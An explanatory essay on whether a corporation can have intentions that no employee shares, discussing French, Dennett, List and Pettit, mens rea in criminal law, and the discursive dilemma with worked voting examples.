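# Corporate intent and individual intent: can a company want something that no employee wants?

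## What it would mean for a company to want something

People often say things like "The company wants to close the Leeds warehouse." Tollefsen (2015) gives two more examples in *Groups as Agents*: Google "intends to develop an automated car", and the National Rifle Association "wants to protect the rights of gun owners". Corporate intent is an intention that someone ascribes to a company itself, rather than to the people who run it or work for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can really have one. Courts in many countries try companies for crimes that require intent, so they need some way to decide whether a company had it. This gets hard when nobody inside the company had that intent.

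Taken literally, the warehouse sentence means that the company itself favours closing the warehouse, and might favour this even if the board, the finance director and the warehouse staff all felt otherwise. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Shussett, in *Group Agency* (2024), traces the difficulty to two assumptions of analytic philosophy: that every action requires an intention, and that a mental state sits in one person's brain, so two people cannot share it. On these assumptions, a company would need an intention in order to act, but it has no brain to hold one.

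Saying that a company wants to close a warehouse may also be shorthand for saying what certain people want. On the simplest version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls a summative account, a group believes or intends something if and only if all or most of its members do. That doesn't quite fit the warehouse case, since most of the company's members may be people who would lose their jobs. The shorthand has to refer to particular people, presumably the directors or whoever else has the authority to close warehouses. Even then, the members of a group can all share a view that the group itself doesn't hold. To illustrate an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, the same article describes a company with two committees, one on the dress code and one on the phone system, which happen to have exactly the same members. Every member thinks spandex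 is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others think so, but it still sounds wrong to say that the phone committee has a view on spandex.

Lawyers often mean something else when they say that a company intended something. In a judgment, "the company intended to defraud its customers" can be a conclusion drawn from a rule of attribution, which counts a particular person's act or state of mind as the company's. If a sales manager lies to customers against the directors' express orders, only some rules of attribution would count her intent as the company's. Whether they do doesn't depend on whether companies have minds.

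A more dismissive view is that all talk of what a company wants is a useful fiction and strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main reasons why few specialists like this view. First, people seriously hold tobacco companies responsible, and they could hardly do so unless the companies really intended what they did. Second, sentences about what a group wants help to predict what it will do. Neither reason is decisive, because it is disputed whether responsibility requires an intention, and the encyclopedia itself grants that false theories can predict well.

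### Wanting, intending, knowing, foreseeing and negligence

Everyday speech blurs several states of mind that a small example can separate. Ruth wants a storm to take down her neighbour's birch, because she would like more sun on her patio, but she need not plan to do anything about it. She intends to cut back her own hedge once she has decided to do it, hired a saw for Saturday and turned down an invitation for that day. She knows that the hedge is hers because she has read the deeds. She foresees that the saw will wake the nurse next door, who works nights, though she doesn't want this and it is no part of her plan. She is negligent if she cuts off the nurse's electricity because she never checked the hedge for a cable, as any careful person would have.

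Ordinary speakers distinguish wanting from intending. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, searched a news database and found that what people intend, plan or decide concerned themselves in 98 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for what they want, wish or hope. They also gave 109 students sentences with the verb missing. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight", 94 percent chose a verb of desire. With "you" removed, 82 percent chose a verb of intention. It seems that a person can want almost anything but can intend only what she herself might do or bring about. In further tests, speakers tended to treat wants as inputs to deliberation and intentions as its results. One of the newspaper examples Malle and Knobe use to illustrate this is about a government, which "intends to introduce annual council elections". So speakers do use "intend"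 for groups, though that doesn't show that groups have intentions.

A person who foresees a result may bring it about intentionally without having intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern. He realises that the water is poisonous and keeps pumping. He intends to pump water, but neither intends nor wants the harm. On the encyclopedia's account, he still poisons the household intentionally, because he knew what he was doing and carried on. The distinction between intending a harm and causing it intentionally matters for companies because much of the harm they do is a by-product of something else.

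In criminal law, mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, defines four kinds. A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk and wasn't. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean "purposely".

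Intending, knowing and negligence all fall under mens rea, although the Code limits negligence to a gross departure from reasonable care, and Ruth's cable might not qualify. Foreseeing also falls under it, as knowledge if she is practically certain of the result, and as recklessness if she sees a serious risk and runs it without justification. Wanting alone does not, so hoping for a storm is not a crime. The line between foreseeing and intending also varies by jurisdiction. In an English murder trial, the jury may find intent if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it, whether or not he wanted it.

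The law treats some of these states of mind as more serious than others. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* reports that in *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan ranked recklessness and negligence below purpose and knowledge because they amount to too little concern about a risk of injury. For some regulatory offences, prosecutors may not have to prove any state of mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*.

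The *Model Penal Code* fits companies awkwardly. It defines an "act" as a bodily movement, and it defines purpose, knowledge and recklessness by what the person is conscious or aware of, yet its definition of "person" includes a corporation "where relevant". A company has no body and, on most views, no consciousness, so the law has to use someone else's movements and awareness instead. Negligence is the exception among the mental elements because it depends on what the defendant should have noticed, so a court could in principle find it without finding that anyone had a particular state of mind.

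### What a company is in law

A company here means a business corporation. The law treats it as a person separate from everyone connected with it. The company can own the Leeds warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe a fine. Its shareholders do not own the warehouse, but they elect a board of directors, which sets policy and appoints the senior managers. When managers and other employees act for the company, their signatures, deliveries and payments count as the company's. The company and its debts can remain even if all of these people leave. Shussett, following Tollefsen, lists this persistence among the marks of a corporate group, along with having a structure and a way of making decisions.

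Legal personhood allows a company to own a warehouse or pay a fine, but it doesn't give the company a state of mind. The law therefore needs rules of attribution, such as respondeat superior, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Countries also differ on which branch of law they use, with Australia and Canada basing corporate liability in criminal law and Germany and Italy basing it in administrative law.

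### Four ways in which no employee wants it

"No employee wants it" can be true for quite different reasons. ("Employee" includes directors and managers for this purpose.)

A procedure can produce a decision that every participant opposes. Suppose the three directors of a bakery chain have agreed to open a shop in Hull if the rent is fair, there is enough demand and they can find staff. They vote on each point separately. Ana doubts that the rent is fair, Ben doubts that there is enough demand and Carla doubts that they can find staff, so each of them thinks the shop would be a mistake. But every point passes by two votes to one, so under their own rule the chain opens the shop. This vote case is an instance of what theorists call the discursive dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a loosely similar case in which politicians, pressed by their constituents, vote for an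 abortion ban that none of them personally believes in. Those politicians vote for the ban itself, whereas the directors vote only on the points that together require them to open the shop.

Knowledge can also be divided among employees. Suppose a chemist at a toy company knows that a certain red paint is poisonous to any child who chews it, and a designer in another building knows that the paint goes on the teething rings. The two have never met, and nobody else at the company knows either fact. Together they have enough information to realise that the company is selling poisonous teething rings, but neither realises it. In this divided-knowledge case, nobody decided to put infants at risk, because nobody could see that the company was doing so.

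A policy can also outlive the people who chose it. In 1998, three managers at an insurance company decided to refuse every claim that came without an original paper receipt, to stop a particular fraud. The fraud ended and the managers retired, but by then programmers had built the rule into the claims software, which still rejects claims from honest customers. The present staff think the rule is silly, and each of them assumes that somebody else must have a reason for it. This leftover-policy case differs from the bakery because people did once intend the refusals, although nobody who works at the insurer now wants them.

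Finally, a harm that nobody wants can result from aims that people do have. The sales team at a delivery firm wants customers, so it promises next-day delivery. The depot manager wants every van on the road, so he puts off servicing. The drivers want their punctuality bonus, so they hurry. A van with worn brakes then hits a cyclist. How bad this looks depends on who foresaw what. A depot manager who knew the brakes were failing is much like the man at the pump, whereas one who never thought about them may only have been negligent. The Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in an Indian city, raises the same problem on a far larger scale.

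An argument that settles one of these cases may not settle the others. The directors' procedure may give the bakery chain a decision of its own, but that would not help with the delivery firm, which never decided to hit a cyclist. Combining the chemist's knowledge with the designer's might give the toy company knowledge, but it wouldn't give it a wish to poison anyone. Someone who thinks that company intentions are always shorthand for the intentions of individuals can point to the three retired managers at the insurer, but will have a harder time finding anyone at the bakery chain. And if the delivery firm is to blame for the crash without having intended it, that answers a question about responsibility but leaves open whether a company can want something.

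### The positions

On one view, a company has intentions of its own because it has a decision structure, made up of a chart of roles and rules for what counts as a company decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group that forms its judgements rationally can be an agent, with attitudes that depend on its members' but are not identical to them. Others hold that only people have intentions. One of them, Kirk Ludwig, explains what companies do through proxy agents, people whose acts count as the group's under an accepted rule. Margaret Gilbert takes a position in between, holding that people who make a joint commitment become a "plural subject" that intends as one. Michael Bratman stays closer to the individuals, holding that their separate intentions amount to a shared one when the plans behind them mesh and everyone knows it. In law, one approach is to find a person with the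 required intent and attribute that intent to the company. A rival approach is to look for fault in the organisation itself, in its policies, culture and systems for controlling risk.

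## The view that a company's decision structure gives it intentions of its own

The best-known argument that a company has intentions of its own is in the American philosopher Peter French's "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). French wanted to show that corporations are full moral persons, with whatever rights and duties persons ordinarily have. Most of the article defends the narrower claim that a company can act intentionally and for its own reasons, which could be true even if companies are not full moral persons.

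French took his definition of an agent from another philosopher, Donald Davidson. A person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one true description. Ouyang and Shiner (1995) give two examples in *Organizations and Agency*. Jo pours away your coffee, meaning only to empty the cup. She didn't intend to deprive you of coffee, but she is the agent because she emptied the cup intentionally. Don spills his coffee because somebody jogs his arm. He isn't the agent of the spill, because he did nothing intentionally under any description of it.

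A single event can therefore have several true descriptions, and only one of them has to mention an intention. French proposed that a boardroom event may have one true description that mentions only people and another that mentions the company. He then had to explain what makes the second description true.

French's answer was the company's decision structure, which has two parts. The first, which he called the grammar of the company's decision-making, is a chart showing who reports to whom and who is responsible for what. The second, which he called its logic, is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as requiring a board vote for spending above a certain sum. Others concern policy, meaning the company's settled aims as they appear in its charter, its annual reports and the precedents it has set. If the right people follow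 the right procedure, the company has made a decision. If the decision also fits or carries out the company's policy, French held, the company has made it for its own reasons, and so intentionally.

A crowd has no such decision structure. In his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, French distinguished crowds, which are only the people in them at the time, from corporations, which remain the same corporations as their members come and go.

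### A board that votes for private reasons

French imagines Gulf Oil deciding whether to join a cartel of uranium producers. The decision falls to three executives, who have a large number of papers from lower down the company, including factual reports, legal opinions, financial forecasts and the positions of various departments. The writers of these papers may have had private reasons for slanting them. French thought that the process would have diluted such reasons before the papers reached the top, because each person's contribution had to pass through colleagues. The three executives then vote to join. French supposes that one of them has taken a bribe. We can also suppose that the second wants to annoy a colleague who opposes the cartel, and that the third hasn't read the papers and wants to go to lunch.

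Three people voted yes, one for money, one out of spite and one because he was hungry. The same event can also be correctly described as Gulf Oil deciding to join the cartel, because under the company's rules a unanimous vote by the holders of those three posts is a company decision. The vote is the decision, not its cause, in the same way that moving a rook to the back rank, in the right position, is checkmate under the rules of chess.

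So far Gulf has made a decision, but French did not think that procedure alone shows an intention, so he also looked at Gulf's policy. Gulf has a settled aim of making money for its shareholders, and a cartel would reduce competition. French concluded that Gulf joined the cartel with the intention of reducing competition and paying higher dividends, although in this version of the story nobody voted for that reason.

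If a company's handbook settles what its policy is, and the handbook forbids bribery, then the policy condition implies that the company can never intend to pay a bribe, even if its managers pay many. French could avoid this odd result because he also looked for policy in a company's past conduct, and twenty years of bribes are better evidence of policy than a rule in a handbook. But then an observer has to infer the company's aims from how it behaves and can't rely on its rules alone.

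### Whether a rule can create an intention

Ouyang and Shiner discuss an objection from the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson's *Corporations and Morality* (1982). Donaldson argued that without employees and shareholders, a company's rules and policies are just items on pieces of paper, and can no more reveal an intention than the rules of a game can reveal what the game intends. A sharper version of the objection is that a rule for recognising decisions shows only what *counts* as the company's intention, and people can make anything count as anything. A golf club could adopt a rule that the club is angry whenever its flag is at half-mast. The club would then count as angry on the day of a funeral, even though nothing at the club was angry.

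Ouyang and Shiner reply that Donaldson has a full human intention in mind, whereas French used a much thinner notion. On their reading, French treated an intention as a deliberate disposition to do something or bring something about, and asked only when a sentence ascribing one is true. They find it plausible that a company's decision structure and policies determine whether such a sentence is true of it. Patricia Werhane, another business ethicist, imagined a company called Robotron, run entirely by robots and computers, which has a complete decision structure and is still not a moral agent. Ouyang and Shiner answer that French never claimed thin intentions were enough for moral agency.

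That second reply is hard to reconcile with their own reading of the article. They point out that French first calls Davidson's kind of agency necessary for moral personhood and by the end calls it necessary and sufficient. If it is sufficient, Robotron is a moral person, which Werhane thought absurd. The Robotron example therefore counts against French's larger claim but not his smaller one, because Werhane grants that Robotron is a system with intentions.

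The reply to Donaldson leaves a difficulty that comes from Davidson himself. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. A man whose aunt is ill has a good reason to visit her, but he may go only because he wants to borrow her car. Gulf has a reason to join the cartel, since this would raise profits, but if the three executives voted out of greed, spite and hunger, the profits may have had nothing to do with the decision. French's test requires only that the decision fit the company's policy, which can happen by luck.

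French's best answer is probably to point to the paperwork behind the cartel proposal. It reached the executives because dozens of people whose job was to look for profitable ventures had prepared it. A proposal to give the company's oilfields to somebody's nephew would never have got that far, and if the three had voted for the nephew anyway, lawyers and auditors would have tried to stop them. The company's aim of making money therefore helped bring about the decision by determining which proposals the executives saw and which votes would stand. This answer saves the example, but it requires the structure to actually steer what the company does, in addition to supplying a rule about what counts as a decision.

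### Treating a company as rational

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, a way of ascribing beliefs and goals that starts from behaviour. Someone taking this stance treats a thing as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. They then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. If this works reliably across a wide range of circumstances, then on Dennett's view the thing really does have those beliefs and wants, and no further fact about what goes on inside it could show otherwise.

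Deborah Tollefsen argued in *Organizations as true believers* (2002) that organisations have beliefs in the same sense as people do. Her article *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, from the same year, argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that ascribe intentions to the group as a whole.

Suppose someone knows nothing about a company's managers but assumes that the company wants to close its Leeds warehouse. She can predict that it won't replace the broken forklift, will let the lease run out, and will advertise its next vacancies in Doncaster. She can still predict this after a stranger replaces the operations director. Dennett made a similar point about a stockbroker who places an order for shares. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle would foresee the broker's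 fingers on the telephone, but would miss that he could have placed the same order through many other movements. Similarly, an observer who followed each employee separately could miss that the warehouse would have closed whoever held the jobs.

But prediction alone may not show whose intention it is. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can accept that statements about what a group wants are literally true without believing that a group mind makes them true. Facts about the individuals might make them true instead. Dennett's followers can reply that to have a belief is to behave in a way that this kind of interpretation captures, and that a company can do this without a group mind as a separate thing that holds the beliefs.

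One objection is that this makes it too easy to have a mind. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, so one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes that the room is at seventeen. Dennett largely accepted this consequence. He placed thermostats at the bottom of a scale with people near the top, and thought that no sharp line separates the things that really have beliefs from the rest. He did exclude some things, such as a lectern. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know.

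Saying that a thermostat wants something adds very little, because anyone who knows about its switch can predict its behaviour just as well without it. Saying that a company wants something adds more, because nobody could list all the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. The warehouse company can pursue the same aim by letting a lease lapse, moving a manager or losing a planning appeal on purpose, and it can try another method if one fails.

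Markets are a harder case, because they too are complicated and nobody can list their parts. When financial journalists write that the market wants a cut in interest rates, they can predict that share prices will rise if the central bank makes the cut and fall if it doesn't. But if the central bank refuses, the market doesn't try another way to get the cut, though individual banks may lobby for it. So ascribing a goal to the market fails on Dennett's own terms. Ascribing beliefs to it works better, since prices respond to news much as a well-informed person's estimates would, and a follower of Dennett may have to accept that a market has something like beliefs.

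### Pettit's tests for a group agent

Philip Pettit sets a higher standard than Dennett, and markets clearly fail it. In their 2011 book, he and Christian List start with the simplest kind of agent, a small robot on a table that notices when a cylinder is lying on its side and sets it upright. The robot has a goal, some representation of how things are, and the ability to act on both. A group with all three is an agent in this minimal sense. It must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent, because a group that intended both to open and to close the same shop could not act on both intentions.

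Pettit's further test is whether people can deal with the group as they would with a person. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), he argues that the group agents people recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others, just as natural persons can. He calls such agents conversable. *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are conversable agents, and conversable agents are fit to be held responsible.

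A company can make commitments and be held to them. The thousands of people who drive to the coast on a hot Saturday form a pattern that a traffic engineer can predict, but they can't, as a group, explain why they are going or promise to leave by six. A bottling company can promise a supplier to buy all of next year's glass from him. If its purchasing manager then signs with a competitor, the supplier can point to the promise, and someone at the company has to cancel one of the contracts or pay for breaking it. Pettit thinks that members who want a group to be rational in this way have to give it an identity and integrity of its own. They have to ask what the company has already said and done, and make their own contributions consistent with it.

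Some philosophers accept all this and still call the group agent a fiction. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit rejects three versions of this view. One version treats talk of what a company wants as a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. But the bottling company, unlike the sea, can make a promise that the supplier can hold it to, and the supplier may win damages if the company breaks it.

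A second version is that the agency belongs to a particular person or people, for whom the company is a front. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held something close to this view. He thought that a multitude becomes one person when a single representative speaks for all of them, and the mind in question is then the representative's. The view could be true of a firm whose owner decides everything. Pettit argues that when several people decide by vote, the group may have to take a position that no majority of them holds, so the view fits such groups badly.

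On the third version, group agents aren't needed to explain the social world, because a complete account of the individuals would explain everything. Pettit's case against this resembles Dennett's point about the stockbroker. Someone who knows what the bottling company is committed to can predict what it will do even as many employees are replaced or change their minds. A list of the present employees' attitudes wouldn't be enough to predict this.

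The political philosopher Lars Moen disputes the claim about prediction. He grants that it may be right to hold some groups responsible, but argues that List and Pettit overlook how members behave when they can foresee the result of a vote. In the bakery example, Ana opposed the shop in Hull only because of the rent, and she honestly believed the chain could find staff. If she can see that every point will pass, she has a reason to vote against the staffing point as well. Her vote and Carla's would then defeat it, and the shop would never open. Someone who had predicted the chain's decision from its commitment to follow its directors' honest judgements would be wrong. To predict it correctly, he would need to know what Ana wanted and what she knew about the others. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen extends this argument to conclude that group agency is a fiction, because one can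 explain a group's attitudes by looking at its members.

How much this matters probably depends on the decision. Ana had a stake in the result and could work out how two colleagues would vote. A clerk who approves a routine invoice usually has no stake in it and doesn't know who will handle it next. Moen's argument is strongest when applied to a small board divided over something important, but much of what companies do is very different.

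### A policy that nobody now supports

The idea of corporate intent fits well with the insurer whose software still requires original paper receipts even though nobody there now supports the rule. On French's account, the company intentionally refuses claims without them, because each refusal follows the recognised procedure and carries out an established policy. French anticipated the objection that a company's policies merely reflect what its current directors want. He replied that policies tend to be more stable than individuals' aims, and that even a company's founders have to blend their different interests into a point of view that belongs to none of them.

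Morrison and Mota, who study organisations, define a corporate mind as a set of long-lived beliefs about how the world is, and intentions about how it will be, that drives what the organisation does. If they are right, the insurer may still believe that a customer without a receipt is probably a cheat long after the last employee who believed it has left.

The refusals alone are weak evidence, however, since a jammed vending machine also keeps refusing coins. Following Dennett's approach, we can look at what happens when something gets in the way of the refusals. Suppose customers start sending photographs of their receipts, and within a month the insurer has changed its software to reject photographs. Its complaints department writes letters defending the rule, and its lawyers appeal when an ombudsman finds against it. Each of these employees may think the rule is silly and only be doing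 their job. Even so, we will predict what the insurer does next if we assume that it wants to refuse these claims, but not if we rely on the employees' opinions. Now suppose instead that the first customer to reach a supervisor gets her money and an apology, and that a programmer deletes the rule that afternoon. In that case the refusals came from old code, and the insurer most likely had no intention of refusing the claims.

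Pettit's test gives the same results. A customer can write to the insurer and ask whether it stands by the rule. If someone with the authority to answer says yes, the company has committed itself, and the customer can hold it to that. The version with the photographs also makes it harder to say that the insurer's intention is only shorthand for what the three managers intended in 1998, because they meant to stop a particular fraud and had no view about photographs.

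### What French later changed

In his 1979 argument, French followed Davidson in treating an intention as a desire coupled with a belief. He later gave up that part of the argument. In *Corporate Ethics* (1995) and "Integrity, Intentions, and Corporations" (1996), he adopted Michael Bratman's theory that an intention is a commitment to a plan. For example, someone who has hired a saw to cut back her hedge has such a commitment.

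Bratman's theory suits companies better because a company's desires are hard to locate, but its plans are in its budgets, contracts and building schedules. The theory also gives French a better reply to Donaldson. A vote that the rules recognise as a decision is an intention only if it goes on to organise what the company does, so that the company moves money, departments make plans that fit the decision, and rival proposals are no longer considered. The golf club's rule about its flag is not an intention, because it doesn't organise anything the club does. French also stopped basing his case on the claim that corporations are persons, and described them as moral actors.

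He later turned to responsibility over time. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, a report on a conference of philosophers and management scholars, describes him using the oil company BP to ask when a company today is responsible for its past. He developed the subject in *The diachronic moral responsibility of firms* (2017). His 1979 article had made the question harder for him, because it claimed that a radical change of policy makes a new corporation. If that were strictly true, a company could escape blame for what it had done by rewriting its aims.

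## How a group can decide what every member rejects

Three managers once favoured the insurer's rule about paper receipts, even if nobody does now, but none of the bakery chain's directors had ever favoured the shop in Hull that their vote committed it to. The best-known example of such a vote is in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002). A company's employees, who also own it, have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to base the decision on three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work, and whether they could each bear the loss of pay. Each employee will favour giving up the rise if they answer yes to all three, and oppose it otherwise.

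Suppose there are three employees, whom we can call Joan, Karim and Lou. After talking it over, they answer as follows.

| | Serious danger? | Would the guard work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Karim | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lou | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question passes two to one, although all three employees oppose giving up the rise. If the votes on the three questions bind the firm, it buys a guard that none of them thinks it should buy. If the firm goes by the last column instead, it does not buy the guard, but its minutes show majorities agreeing that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that everyone can afford it. After an accident, the firm would find it hard to explain why it had not bought the guard.

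None of the three employees has reasoned badly. The problem arises because each majority is a different pair of them, so nobody belongs to all three majorities.

### From courts to workplaces

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, noticed the problem in courts with several judges, in articles from 1986 and 1993. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another thinks the defendant's conduct would have been a breach, but the contract was invalid. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach. Each point has the support of two judges, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable. Legal writers call this the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine determines which points the judges must settle.

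The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the main example in Porello's *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (2017). A convicted man was entitled to a new trial if his confession had been coerced and had affected the verdict. Each point had majority support, but only four of the nine justices accepted both. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think the confession had been coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it had, and the man got a new trial.

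Pettit (2001) introduced the version with employee-owners in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. He preferred the name "discursive dilemma" to "doctrinal paradox". He chose "discursive" because the problem can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, whether or not it has a legal doctrine to follow, and "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two procedures with drawbacks, not a strict contradiction. If it votes on the conclusion, it may contradict its own stated reasons, and if it votes on the premises, it may do what most of its members oppose.

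The same thing can happen when any one reason would be enough. Pettit's employees also consider a clocking-in system, which they will introduce if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One employee accepts only the first reason, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour the system, but each reason loses by two votes to one. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a court case with this structure, taken from Kornhauser and Sager, in which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would be grounds for a retrial. If there were three possible reasons and each employee accepted a different one, all of them would favour the clocking-in system and the firm would still turn it down.

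### How special the case is

Pettit's 2001 version of the safety vote had only two premises, the danger and the guard, and one of the three employees supported the purchase. If there are two premises, both pass, and the number of voters *n* is odd, at least one person will always support the conclusion. Each premise has at most (*n* − 1)/2 votes against it, so there are at most *n* − 1 noes altogether. For everyone to oppose the conclusion, each person would have to vote no at least once, which would take *n* noes. With three premises there can be up to 3(*n* − 1)/2 noes, which is enough for everyone in a group of three or more to vote no at least once.

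Even with three premises, few of the possible votes pass every premise while every employee opposes the conclusion. Three employees each answer three yes-or-no questions, so there are 2⁹, or 512, patterns of answers. A premise passes if no more than one employee rejects it, and anyone who rejects at least one premise opposes the conclusion. So each employee must reject exactly one premise, and no two can reject the same one. Joan can reject any of the three, Karim either of the other two, and Lou has to reject the last, which makes six patterns, or 1.2 percent of the total.

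More often, a majority opposes a conclusion whose premises have all passed. A premise passes if at most one of the three employees rejects it, so each premise can pass in four ways, and all three can pass in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. In one of these, nobody rejects any premise. In another 21, only one employee votes no, because any of the three could reject any of seven combinations of premises. In the remaining 42, or 8.2 percent of all 512 patterns, two or three employees oppose the conclusion. These 42 include the six patterns in which all three oppose it.

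These percentages treat every pattern as equally likely, as if the employees tossed a coin for each answer, and real boards don't vote like that. Suppose instead that each answer has an 80 percent chance of being yes, independently of the others. The chance that a majority opposes a conclusion whose premises have all passed then rises to about 20 percent. The chance of unanimous opposition barely changes, at 1.3 percent, and in this kind of model it stays below 2 percent whatever the chance of a yes. But colleagues who have read the same papers and talked to each other don't answer independently, and the more closely they agree, the less likely a conflict becomes.

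### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that no rule in a very general class, including a two-thirds majority, can solve the problem. They assume that each member's judgments are rational in three ways. The judgments are complete, so for every proposition the member accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent, so she never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, so she accepts any proposition under discussion that follows from the ones she has accepted. List and Pettit ask whether a rule can turn such judgments into group judgments that are rational in the same three ways.

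List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of rational opinions among the members. Anonymity requires it to treat members alike, so the result would be the same if Joan and Karim swapped opinions. Systematicity requires it to treat propositions alike. The group's verdict on a proposition may depend only on which members accept it, and if the same members accept another proposition, the group must give the same verdict on that one too. Majority voting meets all three conditions, as do two-thirds and unanimity rules.

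According to the theorem, no rule can meet these conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. It applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate propositions, as well as the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true.

The proof can leave out the pay and use only two propositions: the danger is serious, and the guard would work. Suppose one person accepts both, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each proposition then has two supporters, and so does the statement that they are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the statement that the propositions are not both true, so completeness requires it to accept that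 both are true. It must then accept each one separately, which it has just refused to do.

A larger group with an odd number of members has the same problem. We can add people in pairs, one who accepts both propositions and one who rejects both, and each pair gives all three statements one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, suppose half think that both propositions are true and half think that they are not both true. Equally many members support each of these two opposing claims, so the rule must treat them alike, and the group accepts both claims or neither.

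List and Pettit compare their result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of alternatives. The condition in their theorem most open to challenge is probably systematicity, which they call demanding. It prevents the employees from treating the seriousness of the danger as a more basic question than whether to give up a pay rise, though most people would say it is. The theorem leaves open the possibility that groups can be rational, but it shows that a group has to give something up and what its options are.

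### What a group can give up

A group that votes on the premises gives up systematicity. The chair takes a show of hands on the danger, the guard and the pay, and the group accepts whatever conclusion follows from the results. This works well if everyone agrees on which questions come first, but List and Pettit point out that no proposition is a premise in itself. Karim might find it obvious that the firm shouldn't give up the rise, and conclude from this that the danger can't be very serious.

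If the employees vote only on the conclusion, they give up completeness, because the firm then has no view about the danger, the guard or the pay. It keeps the money, as everyone wishes, but it can't give a reason, because two of the three employees reject each of the three reasons for refusing. This matters more for a company that has to account for itself to a safety inspector or a court than for friends choosing a restaurant, who may not need a reason.

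A group can also decide questions in order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September it can't decide on the merits whether to cut other spending unless it breaks one of those promises. The order can make a large difference. Suppose the employees first vote unanimously to keep the pay rise, then agree by majority that the guard would work and that the loss of pay would be bearable. To be consistent, the firm must now hold that there is no serious danger, although two of the three employees think there is. If they had left the question of whether the loss is bearable until last, the firm would have had to hold that it is unbearable. Whoever writes the agenda may therefore determine whether the firm holds that there is a serious danger.

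The group can also give up anonymity and let one person, or a few, settle any conflict. List and Pettit think directors implicitly have this authority in many corporate bodies, subject to a possible shareholder revolt. Or the group can demand a very large majority. If it has *k* questions and accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, it will never contradict itself. With four questions and three employees, this means unanimity. The firm would decline to give up the rise and would have no opinion on the other three questions.

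Majority voting is also safe if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group can't decide something that everyone rejects. Joan, Karim and Lou can't line up like this, because each of them is alone in rejecting some premise, and the three of them would all have to stand at the two ends of the row.

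Porello keeps the voting rule but changes the logic. In ordinary logic, a group that accepts "the danger is serious" and "the guard would work" must accept the two together. Porello uses a logic with two kinds of "and". One requires the same people to support both halves, while the other allows different people to support each half. If the agreed rule for giving up the rise uses the stricter "and", the firm can accept all three premises separately and still refuse to give it up, without contradiction. This accurately describes how the employees voted, but anyone dealing with the firm will still find it strange that it accepts three premises and refuses to act on them together.

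### From voting to group attitudes

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit develop a philosophical conclusion from these results. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless something about the members changes. Yet the group's attitude to a given question need not match what the members think about it.

In a second firm, all three employees might think that the danger is trivial. Everyone in both firms opposes giving up the pay rise, but if both firms vote on premises, the first buys the guard and the second doesn't. So members' views on the pay rise aren't enough to work out what their firm has decided about it. We also need to know what they think about the other questions.

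Two groups whose members hold the same opinions can reach different decisions if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion. So members' attitudes determine the firm's attitudes only if we count the members' acceptance of a procedure among them.

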